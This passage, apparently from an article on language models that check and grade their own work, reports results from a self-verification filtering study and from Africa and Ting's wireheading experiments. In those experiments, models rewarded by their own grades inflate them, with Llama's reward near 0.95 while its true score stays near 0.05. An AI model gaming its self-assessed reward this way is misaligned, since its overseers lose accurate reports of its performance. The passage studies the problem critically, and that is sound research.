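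Guessing the question from the solution could catch the misreading in the baker problem. Someone who saw only that 48 × 7 = 336 and that five sixths of 336 is 280 would probably guess that the question asks how many rolls the baker sold, which doesn't match "How many are left?" But if the solution ends with "so 280 rolls are left", the guess will probably repeat the misreading, and the solution may pass.

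Repeating the checks makes the filter stricter but not necessarily more accurate. If a correct solution had an independent 95 percent chance of passing each of the 15 checks, only 46 percent of correct solutions would pass them all. A wrong solution with a 60 percent chance of passing each check would almost never pass all 15. But if the model misreads the question the same way every time, its wrong solution could pass every check.

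To isolate the effect of the filter, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on unfiltered solutions. This raised its accuracy on two sets of competition problems by an average of about 2.4 points, compared with 4.9 points when the solutions were filtered with a simple correctness prompt and 8.4 when they were filtered with the three checks. On programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, while training on filtered ones raised it by about 4.2.

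The benefit of filtering in mathematics is less certain than these averages suggest. Much of it comes from a 10-point gain on the 2026 AIME problems by one combination of solution count and filter strictness. The other eight combinations gained between 1.0 and 4.7 points on the same problems. On the four problem sets used to choose among versions of the model, scores rose by an average of 3.8 points with unfiltered training and 5.0 points with the strictest filter.

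A test without training gives more direct evidence that the verdicts contain useful information. Qwen3-4B wrote up to eight solutions to each test problem and returned one that passed the checks. Its accuracy rose from 59.3 to 68.0 percent on the AIME problems and from 39.3 to 45.3 percent on the other set. This took up to 168 model calls per problem. Qwen3-0.6B gained only 1.0 and 2.6 points, so a very small model may benefit much less from its own checks.

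### When the grade becomes the reward

Training on a model's own verdicts goes wrong more easily if the verdict itself earns the reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. "Wireheading" means tampering with the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Reinforcement learning rewarded them under three conditions:

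- The reward was the true score, and the model gave no grade.
- The model graded its answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- The model graded its answer, and that grade was the reward.

When a model's reward is the grade it gives its own answer, the reward no longer depends on the answer's quality. A model that honestly grades its summary 0.2 would earn 0.8 more by grading it 1. When Llama was trained this way on the summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. Its true score was about 0.20 when that score was used as the reward instead.

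Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. It was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews, and they suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation. But the measure can't exceed 1 minus the average true score. A model that classifies 80 percent of reviews correctly can't have an inflation above 0.20, even if it always gives itself full marks. The difference between tasks may therefore mostly reflect how well the models did them.

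Inflating grades didn't always stop a model from learning the task. Mistral reached 75 percent accuracy in arithmetic even though its own grades determined its reward.

Separating the grade from the reward lowered inflation on the summaries from about 0.92 to 0.55. Inflation was near zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews. The remaining 0.55 isn't necessarily overconfidence, because the true score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words they share with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can get a low ROUGE score, so a model may be right to grade it highly.

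Separating judging from answering removes the reason to inflate grades, but it doesn't reward accurate ones. Chen and colleagues reward accuracy by having the model judge its own answers and using an answer key to decide whether each verdict earns a reward. *Self-Verified Distillation* has no answer key, but its training never directly rewards a lenient verdict, because the original model gives all its verdicts before training begins and the training data contain only the accepted solutions. If someone repeated the procedure for several rounds, however, the updated model would do the judging, and it could become more lenient without anyone noticing, since there is no answer key to check against.
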